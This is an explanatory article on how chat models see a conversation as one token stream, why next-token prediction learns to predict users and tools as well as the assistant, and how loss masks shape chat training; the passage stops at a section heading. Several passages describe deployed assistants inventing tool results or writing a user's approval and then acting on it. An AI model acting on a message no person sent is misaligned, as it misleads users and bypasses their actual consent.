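# Why a next-token predictor can write the user's messages and the tools' outputs as well as the assistant's replies

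## How a conversation becomes one stream of text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In a chat, a person types a question, an assistant answers, and sometimes a tool such as a search engine or a weather service supplies facts in between. These look like separate parties on the screen, but the model receives the whole exchange as one continuous text, with no separate channel for each party. Marks in the text show where each party's words begin and end, and the model adds to the end of the text.

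A model that can continue such a text as the assistant can, in principle, continue it as any other participant. It can write what the user would type next, or the data that a weather service would send back. Researchers use this ability to build simulated users and simulated software. It also leads to some faults in deployed assistants, such as writing a message that no person sent and then acting on it.

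### Tokens and prediction

Models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the average token for Claude, the company's model, as about 3.5 English characters. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Key Concepts*, part of Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries, of which 151,643 stand for pieces of ordinary text. That leaves three entries, and the documentation lists three control tokens, which mark the end of a document, the start of a speaker's turn and the end of a turn.

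Given the tokens so far, x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which gives the distribution p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one.

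The formula has no term for who is speaking. When the speaker affects what comes next, the model has to infer who is speaking from the preceding tokens.

### From base model to assistant

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

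The result is a chat-tuned assistant. The *LLM literacy series*, a set of online explainers, gives the same request to the base and chat-tuned versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B. The base version continues the text instead of answering because, the series explains, nothing had identified the text as a conversation.

The later stages of training change which continuations are likely, but the model still predicts text by the same procedure. Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used library for running open models, says in its guide *Chat templates* that the "critical insight" for understanding chat models is that they "continue a sequence of tokens" with or without chat training.

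### One exchange as one string

Take a short exchange. A user asks an assistant for the weather in Oslo. The developer has given the assistant a tool, get_weather, which takes a location and returns the current weather as JSON, a plain-text format for data that pairs names with values. The assistant calls the tool, the tool returns its data, the assistant answers, and the user replies. Here is the whole of it as the single string that the model receives, with the control marks put into words:

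> *(system turn opens)* You are a helpful assistant. You may call get_weather, which takes a location and returns the current weather as JSON. *(turn ends)* *(user turn opens)* What's the weather in Oslo right now? *(turn ends)* *(assistant turn opens)* {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo, Norway"}} *(turn ends)* *(tool turn opens)* {"temperature": 4, "unit": "C", "conditions": "light rain"} *(turn ends)* *(assistant turn opens)* It's 4 °C in Oslo, with light rain. *(turn ends)* *(user turn opens)* Thanks. Will it still be raining this evening? *(turn ends)*

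A role tag opens each turn and labels it as system (standing instructions), user, assistant or tool. An end-of-turn token closes the turn. The chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into a string like this one. The string also contains the description of get_weather. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company inserts tool descriptions into the system message, in a syntax that the model was trained on, and bills the developer for those tokens like any others.

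Templates vary across model families, so the same role becomes quite different tokens. For this reason, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that moved identical text from one role to another, lists the exact opening and closing marks for each model it covers. Even two models built from the same base can use different templates, and Hugging Face gives Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B as an example. It warns that using the wrong marks makes such models drastically worse.

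Templates also differ in where they put the tool's data. The template in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), for a model in Google's Gemma family, has a separate role for it, as the Oslo string does. Qwen instead puts the data inside a user turn, between an extra pair of marks, and describes tool results as "special user messages". So a Qwen model receives the Oslo temperature under the same role tag as the question about Oslo, and only the inner marks distinguish the weather service's data from the person's words.

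Qwen says its base models have not learned the chat template. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different approach. PLaMo 2's developers had already used a special separator token in pretraining, including on question-and-answer data, and they built the chat template around the same token to smooth the transition from pretraining to chat training. The boundary between general text and chat text can therefore be rather blurred before chat training starts.

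### Who writes which part

At run time, people, the model and ordinary programs all add text to the string. The harness is the software around the model that halts it, runs tools, and pastes the tools' results and the user's messages into the string.

| Part of the Oslo string | Who writes it at run time |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the description of get_weather | A person (the developer) |
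| The question about Oslo | A person (the user) |
| The call to get_weather, with its end-of-turn token | The model |
| The JSON with the temperature | A program (the weather service) |
| The sentence that reports 4 °C, with its end-of-turn token | The model |
| The thanks and the question about the evening | A person (the user) |
| Every role tag, and the end-of-turn tokens after system, user and tool text | A program (the harness) |

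OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, describes a similar division. The application sets the role of each message, and the model generates the content of assistant messages, along with a flag that hands control back. The document adds that a language model can continue any text, but that OpenAI has tuned its models on conversations in which they are "only designed to play one participant".

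The table describes the normal case, but the tags don't guarantee it. A role tag records where the harness put a piece of text, which may not show who wrote it. OpenAI uses the user role for what people type but also calls it "a catch-all" for other data that the model should receive, and it lets developers send assistant messages that no model generated. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness adds a user message before the person's first one, with a few lines that give the current folder and the type of command shell. Developers also sometimes write the first words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, which Hugging Face recommends for getting output in a strict format. All of these look to the model like genuine messages in those roles.

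### The harness loop

The Oslo string grows in steps, and the model runs twice before the user sees an answer.

1. The harness takes the system text and the user's question, applies the chat template and adds the role tag that opens an assistant turn.
2. The model writes the call to get_weather one token at a time, and then the end-of-turn token. The software that draws the tokens watches for that token and stops there.
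3. The harness recognises a tool call in the output and runs the real get_weather program with "Oslo, Norway" as the location.
4. The harness pastes the returned JSON into the string under the tool tag, opens a new assistant turn and sends the whole string to the model again, from the beginning.
5. The model writes the sentence about 4 °C and another end-of-turn token. This output contains no tool call, so the harness displays the sentence and waits for a person.
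6. The user types a reply, the harness appends it under the user tag, and the loop starts over.

Bolin writes that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the servers can reuse earlier computation. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls before the user's next turn.

The model does nothing in step 3. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the model writes a correct call to a temperature function. The function is a stub that returns 22 for every city. The harness code inserts "22" into the tool's slot, and the model, with only that text to go on, writes that it is 22 °C in Paris right now.

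A harness can also halt the model at a stop sequence, which is a string the developer chooses in advance, or at a length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes returned with each reply from Claude. The harness can use these codes to distinguish a finished answer from a tool call, a stop sequence or a reply cut off for length.

Claude predicts the end of its turn as it predicts any other token, and the prediction depends on who seems due to speak next. The same guide describes a fault that results from this. Some developers add a line of user text after every tool result, so the history shows the user speaking after each one. Claude sometimes follows that pattern by ending its turn at once, which returns an empty reply of two or three tokens.

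### When nothing halts the model

The end-of-turn token is an entry in the vocabulary with a probability, like "rain" or "Oslo", and producing it does not stop the network. According to Qwen's documentation, most software for running models does not support end-of-turn tokens and stops at an end-of-sequence token instead, so Qwen's developers register the end-of-turn token as the end-of-sequence token. If they did not, the software would feed the token back in as input, and the model would return a distribution for the next token.

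After the sentence about 4 °C and its end-of-turn token, the Oslo string would usually continue with the tag that opens a user turn, then something a user might type, such as thanks or a question about the evening. After the call to get_weather, it would usually continue with the tool tag and JSON containing a temperature. A model that isn't stopped there could write that JSON itself, with a believable temperature for Oslo that didn't come from a weather service. Such failures occur in deployed systems.

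The string can also end in the middle of a turn. If it ends after "What's the weather in", the model has to complete the user's sentence by spreading its probability over place names. If it ends after "temperature" in the JSON, the model has to supply a number. The same weights perform the same computation at each of these points, but the continuations may not be equally good, partly because developers often train chat models with a loss mask, which excludes the user's and the tools' tokens from the training penalty.

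Older interfaces show the run-on more clearly because their tags were ordinary words. Anthropic's *Completions* documents an earlier way of calling Claude, in which the prompt alternated between paragraphs beginning with "Human:" and "Assistant:". The models' built-in stop sequence was the "Human:" label, so the software cut the text where the next speaker's turn would have started and returned everything before it. According to Anthropic's migration guide, the old interface returned the same code whether the model ended its turn naturally or reached a stop sequence set by the developer.

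Small errors in the template can still make a model write the user's words today. Hugging Face warns that if the harness leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Without any tags, nothing marks where one speaker stops and the next starts. One commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, imagines an untagged conversation that ends with a request to explain language models as if to a five-year-old. A model might well continue with the same request for a six-year-old and then a seven-year-old, and the commenter reports having seen base models do this many times.

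In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) deliberately have a model write the user's next message. After the model answers a question, they append the tag that opens a user turn, where a harness would normally wait for a person, and let the model keep writing. In their notation, u = M([q; a]), where q is the user's question, a the assistant's answer, M the model and u the user's next message. In their main setting, M also writes a. The experiment needs no new training or second network, only a chat template that lets the model keep generating after the user tag.

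## Why predicting the next token means learning every speaker

If the string ends with a user tag, the model writes the user's next message. Whether that message sounds like a real user depends on what the model learned in pretraining, when it was trained to predict every token of every document, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### The loss over a whole transcript

The penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave the token a probability of 1/2, two bits if the probability was 1/4, and almost zero if the model predicted the token with near certainty.

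By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Each token in a conversation belongs to one party, so the terms sort into groups:

L = L(user) + L(assistant) + L(tool) + L(rest)

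L(tool), for example, is the sum of −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the positions in the tool's turns, and L(rest) covers the system text and the tags. The model uses the same weights for every group, and each term depends on all the text before it. L(tool) therefore measures how well the model predicts what a program returns after a particular call in a particular conversation.

The same split applies to any record of an agent acting in an environment, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The chain rule factors the probability of such a record into a policy, p(action | history), and dynamics, p(observation | history, action). Next-token prediction on the record trains both with one network and one loss. But if the record lists each observation before the action that caused it, the same training teaches the model to guess the action from its result.

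Developers can also train a dialogue model to predict only one speaker. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) write in *NTPP* that most spoken dialogue systems learn p(b | a), the probability of one speaker's audio given the other's, which does not train them to predict speaker a. Their own model predicts a pair of audio tokens at each time step, one for each speaker, and so learns the joint distribution p(a, b). Swapping the speakers' channels changed its results less than those of the systems they compared it with. Pretraining on text also teaches a model the joint distribution of what the speakers say.

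At any one position, let q be the distribution that the next token really follows, given the text so far, and let p be the model's prediction. The expected loss is

Σ q(x) × (−log₂ p(x)) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of q, the uncertainty that remains even when the prediction equals q. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting p when the truth is q. Because ln z is at most z − 1, the sum of q(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)) is at most Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) = 0. So D is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q.

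Suppose that after a weather report 70% of users write some form of thanks and 30% write something else. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits. One that predicts 90% and 10% has an expected loss of 1.10 bits, and one that gives thanks a probability of 100% incurs an infinite loss the first time a user writes anything else. The same arithmetic applies to the assistant's and the tool's text, so the expected loss of the transcript is lowest when the model matches each speaker's true distribution. This assumes the network can represent all those distributions at once.

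### Results that the text determines

In one transcript, the assistant calls a calculator with calc(17*24) and the tool returns 408. A model that has learned only that the answer has three digits spreads its probability evenly over 900 numbers, so its loss on the result is log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. A model that can multiply, and gives 408 a probability of 99%, has a loss of about 0.015 bits.

A model can improve its prediction before it can do the full multiplication. Since 7 × 4 is 28, the answer must end in 8, and a model that has learned this rule has 90 candidates left, for a loss of 6.5 bits. If it can also estimate that the product lies between 350 and 449, ten candidates remain and the loss falls to 3.3 bits. To eliminate the remaining loss, the model has to compute the product.

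Even a model that can't do arithmetic can predict the assistant's next sentence, which reports that 17 × 24 is 408, with almost no loss, because it can copy the number from earlier in the text. In this transcript, nearly all the pressure to learn multiplication comes from predicting the tool's tokens, which the deployed model doesn't need to write.

Text can be far harder to predict than it was to produce, and sometimes too hard for a model, even when the earlier text determines what comes next. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply, but a predictor that reads the product first has to factor it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage that for large primes. His other example is a list of hashes,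 which are codes computed from short texts, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

### The user as a hidden variable

A user's next message depends on things that the transcript doesn't contain: what the person wants, how they feel, how much they understand. Call all of this z. The best prediction averages over the possible values of z, weighted by how likely the text so far makes each one:

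p(next | text) = Σ p(next | z, text) × p(z | text)

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, write out this formula for language models, where z is the writer's intention, emotional state or anything else the model can't observe. They point out that nobody knows what form z takes, so developers train the network on the left-hand side directly. A network that computes the left-hand side correctly behaves as though it had done the inference on the right-hand side.

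Suppose half the people who ask about the weather in Oslo are deciding what to wear that evening, and half are developers trying out the tool. Suppose the words "right now" are three times as likely to come from the people getting dressed. A question with those words then shifts the odds from even to three to one in favor of someone getting dressed. If 40% of the people getting dressed and 4% of the developers go on to ask about the evening, the model should give that follow-up a probability of 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.04, or 31%. A model that ignored the wording would give it 22%, and its loss would be about half a bit higher when the follow-up came.

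A speaker's mood and skill also help predict what they will write next. Someone who has just typed "I already told you that" is more likely to be curt in the next message too. Someone who pastes a full error trace is more likely to ask about a specific function than someone who reports that the program is broken. A good predictor also has to anticipate mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a person well enough to imitate their mistakes without being prone to them herself.

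*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models text with a hidden variable of this sort. Each document in the model has a latent context, such as "friends in a bar", which raises the probability of words like "beer" and "wine". A predictor that uses only the last few words loses this context and may well continue with words that fit a restaurant meal instead.

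There is a limit to how much text can reveal about intent. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a ceiling on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words of an utterance alone. It holds even for a perfect learner with infinite data. They divide the uncertainty about the meaning M that remains after the utterance U into two parts:

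H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that would remain even for a listener who shared the context C, and I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that sharing C would remove. The paper borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that a coworker should bring him one. If a request could mean any of four things and one bit of uncertainty remains, the paper's bound implies that at most about 81% of guesses will be correct.

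Context includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical setting, so a long transcript supplies some of the context that a single utterance lacks. The model also doesn't have to recover the speaker's intent to minimize log loss. When several intents are possible, it gets the lowest loss by blending its predictions of what the person would write under each one.

Log loss on what people actually wrote is also hard to replace as a training signal. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small chat-tuned model to produce the next turn in everyday two-person dialogues. With ordinary log-loss training, the mean log-probability of the real replies rose from −3.56 to −1.72. When a second model instead provided the training signal, by scoring how closely each reply matched the real one in meaning and information, the mean fell to −4.4. In blind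 comparisons against real replies, two annotators preferred the log-loss model's turn 47% of the time and never preferred the judge-trained model's, which was wordy and full of needless affirmations. Letting the model reason first, and rewarding reasoning that made the real reply more likely, did slightly better than ordinary log-loss training, with a mean log-probability of −1.24 and a preference rate just under 50%. With 100 samples and one small model, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the two training signals is large.

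### The temperature in Oslo

After the call to get_weather, a good model can predict nearly every token of the JSON, including the braces, the names "temperature" and "unit", and the letter C. Nothing in the Oslo string determines the temperature itself, so the best a model can do is match the spread of temperatures that weather services report in conversations like this one. If the system text gave a date in November, the spread might cover a dozen whole degrees about evenly, which would add log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, to the expected loss. This is the entropy term H(q). Only a measurement of the temperature could remove it, so a larger network or a longer training run would not reduce it.

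If the model writes the number, the software draws a token from the model's distribution and gets, say, 6. That number is plausible because it comes from the right distribution, but it has no connection to the actual conditions in Oslo that day, and it will match the real reading about one time in twelve. Lowering the sampling temperature so that the software always picks the most likely number would hardly improve those odds.

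The text also doesn't show the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty is in the probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the text contains only the token drawn from it. In an assistant's turn, the model can write "I can't check the weather", but a weather service returns a single figure without comment, so an accurate imitation does too.

Tool results vary in how much the transcript determines:

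| Call | What determines the result | Lowest-loss prediction |
|---|---|---|
| calc(17*24) | The call itself | Nearly all the probability on 408 |
| Reading a file that the assistant wrote earlier | Text further up in the transcript | A copy of the file |
| Recovering a text from its hash | The call, but only through an enormous computation | The text in principle; in practice a guess |
| get_weather for Oslo | The weather at that moment | A spread over plausible temperatures |
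| Rolling a die | Chance | 1/6 for each face |

All of these can appear under the same tag and in the same format. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction for factual knowledge in general, predicting that models working from text alone will be strong where dense, stable writing is a good proxy for the facts, and fragile where the facts are recent, obscure or dependent on measurement.

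### Simulators, authors and predictors

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus gave the best-known version of the argument that one predictor contains many speakers. Janus defines a simulator as any model that has learned by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as language models do with text. The definition, which a participant quotes in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, compares such a model to a predictive model of physics. A physics model can start from some state and run forward a step at a time to produce a simulated history, in which the same laws govern everything, including the people. A language model extends text in the same way, one token at a time.

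On this view the network is the rule, and the characters in the text are what the rule carries forward. janus calls these characters simulacra, and the user, the assistant and the weather service in the Oslo string are all examples. janus also argued that a predictor can outdo every individual whose writing it learned from, because it learns how all their situations and responses fit together. janus noted too that most training texts leave out much of what decided their next token, which is the general form of the difficulty with the Oslo temperature.

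Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes and tests the more limited claim that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then influence what the models write. In his account of where text comes from, a population contains agents with various beliefs and desires, each agent forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention leads to an utterance. Training data contain only the utterances, but those within a single document usually share an author, so representing that author can help a model predict the rest of the document.

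His toy experiment shows the effect with an artificial encyclopedia that contradicts itself because its authors hold different beliefs. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each written by a single author, and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type and 36% only with an O-type, close to the even mix in the data. A simple linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type.

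Andreas cites earlier studies as evidence from natural text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Lin and colleagues changed only the implied author of the answers. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a neutral prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when it was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas says these studies cover only narrow parts of an agent's mental state, and he doesn't claim that models represent whole people.

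Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator". He asks the reader to imagine making up nonsense words, ending with "mongo", and then to imagine a mind that knows the speaker well enough to give "mongo" a 20% probability in advance. Predicting the word is much harder than saying it, and he doubts that the best way to predict it is to become a copy of the speaker. A person can predict how a flint will chip without becoming a flint. He concludes that the training task is harder than being human, and that a network that gets good at it probably won't think as humans do.

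The dispute is smaller than it looks. One participant in the discussion pointed out that janus's simulators continue patterns in text and don't have to contain detailed simulations of people. On either view, a model needs information about the user to predict the user's tokens with low loss.

### Whether the loss forces a model to learn all this

These arguments describe the model with the lowest possible loss, but training produces some other model. One critic in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post objected that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function favors. Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering a narrower claim, that a model which imitates human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Another participant defended him by arguing that a human-level model's loss can still fall. Neither reply shows that a given network will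 learn a given speaker, so "forces" is too strong a word. The loss creates pressure to improve at every position, and the strength of that pressure depends on how many bits are at stake and how often they come up.

Limited capacity is one obstacle to learning every speaker. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, whereas planning algorithms, as Andreas notes, search through branching possibilities for as long as they need. Models can overcome part of this limit by writing out intermediate steps, but they can't do so between a tool call and its result. A calculator's answer directly follows the call, and its leading digit can depend on carries from all the digits below it, so a model may be much less accurate than the calculator on large products. However, predicting different speakers requires much of the same knowledge. What a network has stored about Oslo's climate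 helps it predict the user's complaint about rain, the assistant's summary and the weather service's JSON, so a network with limited space benefits from storing it once and using it for every speaker.

Training puts little weight on rare text because each skill affects the average loss in proportion to how often it is useful. If one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit calculator call, learning to multiply lowers the average by about 0.00001 bits per token. A company's private API may not appear in the data at all. Related text partly makes up for this, since multiplication also appears in textbooks and invoices. Andreas gives the example of a text that starts to argue that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written one. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe, which it can learn from the many other authors with odd beliefs.

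Shortcuts are harder to rule out. In the calculator case, a rule about the last digit and a rough estimate remove 6.5 of the 9.8 bits of uncertainty without any multiplication. A model might likewise learn that users say thanks after an answer, without representing whether the answer helped them. Andreas warns that a model learning hidden variables from unlabelled data often learns the wrong ones, and thinks that even a few documents with notes on their authors' beliefs and goals might help. He opens with a GPT-3 sample in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and also ate it throughout her childhood because her mother always made it. Each sentence is plausible, but no one person could have meant both. Still, the calculator shortcut leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so replacing it would improve the model's predictions. Further training therefore tends to replace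 such shortcuts, though there is no guarantee of when or whether this will happen in a particular network.

Another objection, from Zhu, is that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately learning the effects of actions, particularly when the actions are unfamiliar or the interaction is long. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) gives one reason. It treats text as a lossy projection of an environment's states, and much of what happens is never written down. A record of a terminal session shows the commands and what they printed, but not the files on the disk.

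Models sometimes represent facts that the text leaves out. Andreas describes experiments in which Li and colleagues read the state of objects in text adventures and laboratory protocols from a model's internal representations with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that followed from the text but didn't appear in it. When they edited the representation of a full beaker to make the beaker empty, the model stopped producing instructions to pour from it. Zhu cites similar evidence from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, and reports that further training on records of interaction improves predictions of what actions do. So models can learn dynamics from text, but plausible output is poor evidence that they have, and direct tests against real programs are better evidence.

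### Text that the model wrote itself

Another weakness of recorded actions is that people chose them based on what they already knew. Suppose the training data contain many calls to delete a file, nearly all made by someone who had just seen the file in a listing, so the tool almost always reports success. A model that has learned this pattern will predict success after a deletion call even when it made up the file's name.

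Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. Its predictions about the expert are faultless. It gives each box a 1/2 probability of being opened, and once it sees the expert open box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty. If the model itself chooses, and picks box 1 at random, it again predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 held the prize whenever the expert opened it. The correct probability is 1/2, since a random pick carries no information about where the prize is.

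In symbols, let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what is inside. Conditioning on the choice gives

p(o | a) = Σ p(o | θ, a) × p(θ | a)

where p(θ | a) is 1 for the opened box, because an expert's choice reveals θ. When the model has made the choice itself, the correct formula is

p(o | do(a)) = Σ p(o | θ, a) × p(θ)

with 1/2 for each location, as before. The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, marks an action that the model took without knowing θ. It cuts the inference from the action back to its usual causes and leaves the inference forward to its effects.

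In a chat, everything the model writes is an action of this kind, and the network conditions on it along with everyone else's words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts the correction that there are tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. The assistant hasn't looked at the menu, but the network conditions on its claim as if it had, because people who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually looked.

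They also simulate a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They print three runs of twenty rounds each. A model that conditions on its own choices settles on a wrong machine in two of the runs, and in one of those it plays the same bad machine nineteen times and wins five times. A model that treats its choices as interventions tries more machines and ends up mostly on the best one in all three runs.

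The model keeps favoring a machine after losses because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The expert would be six times as likely to choose that machine if it were the best as if some particular other machine were. Conditioning on the choice therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen machine over the other one by six. A loss should divide those odds by only three, so a losing round doubles them and leaves the model more confident in the machine than before.

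In the Oslo string, the hidden variable is the weather. If the harness fails to stop the model after its call and the model writes a temperature of 6, the next assistant turn will very probably report 6 °C, as it would after a real result, because numbers in that place in the training text came from weather services. Likewise, if a model writes an approval in the user's turn, it will later treat the approval as evidence of what the user wants. With calc(17*24) there is no hidden variable, so it does no harm if the model writes 408 itself and relies on it afterwards. Ortega and colleagues say that the effect is negligible when the observations already reveal most of what is hidden. It is large when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot collect more.

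People sometimes confuse this problem with the more familiar one of drift. A participant in the 2023 discussion, following the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that every token a model samples takes the text slightly further from anything a human would have written. Their example was that ChatGPT, playing chess, might write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, and then continue as if it had. Another participant answered that prompts are unusual text too, and that a model good enough at staying within its distribution should pull the text back towards normal. Better models can reduce drift, but the problem in *Shaking the foundations* would remain for a perfect predictor with unlimited data, because such a predictor has correctly learned that experts' actions reveal what experts know.

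*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) restates the problem for agents that act by predicting what a successful agent would do, and adds a related one. Suppose most players in the records who try a strong opening then play badly and lose. The predictor correctly associates the opening with defeat, so an agent that follows its predictions will avoid the opening, even if it could have played the rest of the game well.

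Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model acts, an expert then shows what they would have done at that point, and the log loss applies to the expert's action. The model's own action stays in the record, but the model learns not to treat it as evidence. The method needs an expert who can respond during training. A stored transcript isn't enough, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the transcript follows from an action the model didn't take.

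Pretraining uses only stored text, so a base model is never trained on the consequences of what it writes. Chat training changes this to some extent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat-trained models are better at distinguishing when they are acting as the assistant from when they are only reading.

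## What chat training keeps and removes

Pretraining scores a model on every speaker's tokens. Chat training usually scores it only on the assistant's, so the model gets no further direct practice at writing as the user or the tools. Chat training isn't designed to erase what the model has already learned about them, though some of that knowledge may change.

### The masked loss on the Oslo string

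Developers leave out the other speakers with a loss mask, which gives each token a weight of 1 or 0. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, a study of training on records of agents at work, write the masked loss as

L = −(1 / Σ mₜ) × Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is the weight of token xₜ and both sums run over the whole string. With every weight set to 1, this is the pretraining loss again, averaged per token. For the Oslo string, the typical weights are:

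| Part of the Oslo string | Pretraining | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the description of get_weather | 1 | 0 |
| The question about Oslo | 1 | 0 |
| The tags that open the assistant's turns | 1 | 0 |
| The call to get_weather, with its end-of-turn token | 1 | 1 |
| The JSON with the temperature | 1 | 0 |
| The sentence that reports 4 °C, with its end-of-turn token | 1 | 1 |
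| The thanks and the question about the evening | 1 | 0 |

Of the four groups of terms in the pretraining loss, only L(assistant) remains.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes code that applies the chat template to everything before the assistant's reply, including the tag that opens the assistant's turn, and counts the tokens. The code then sets the training label at each of those positions to −100, which the loss function ignores. The model still computes a prediction at every position, but errors in predicting the system prompt and the user's message don't add to the loss.

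Developers differ over which parts of the assistant's text to score. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose two versions follow different rules. The Instruct version learns from every assistant turn, while the Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learns only from the last assistant turn and its reasoning. To use the earlier turns as well, the developers make up to five examples from one conversation, each with a different assistant turn as the target.

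*AgentTune* (2026) describes a method that gives tool calls a weight of 2 and ordinary replies a weight of 1, because a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. *FaithEyes* (2026) uses some training examples that contain a deliberately wrong first attempt followed by a correct one. It masks the wrong attempt as well as the tools' output, so the model learns to write the correction without learning to make the mistake.

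### Why reinforcement learning leaves out the tools' tokens

In reinforcement learning with tools, the model writes the assistant's parts, the harness pastes in real results, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, give the usual loss for one attempt as

L = −Σ Aₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the text of the model's action at step t and hₜ is everything before it. Aₜ is the advantage, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected and negative if it went worse. In the recipe of the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the model tries each task several times, and the advantage is an attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts, with longer attempts counting for more. If one of four equally long attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage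 is 1, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/3.

If the mask did not cover the JSON from the weather service, training on a failed attempt would make a temperature of 4 less likely after the call, even though the service returned 4. Training on a successful attempt would make 4 more likely, however unusual that reading was. Ordinary log loss is lowest when the model matches the true distribution of tool results, but weighting it by the advantage would favor whichever results happened to come before a success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls it meaningless to reinforce or suppress text that the model did not write.

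*ReToolSQL* (2026), on a model that queries databases, adds that an unmasked loss would reward the model for memorizing rows from its training databases. The model is meant to learn when and how to inspect a database, since other databases will have different contents.

*Tool-Star* (2025) reports that when a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained without the mask to use several tools, including search and Python, its reward quickly collapsed to −1. Earlier experiments with a single tool had not shown this, and the paper suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. The evidence comes from one small model, but the argument from the advantage applies to models of any size.

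That argument doesn't rule out training on the tools' tokens with ordinary log loss. Lu and colleagues add a separate loss for predicting those tokens during reinforcement learning.

### What the mask leaves in place

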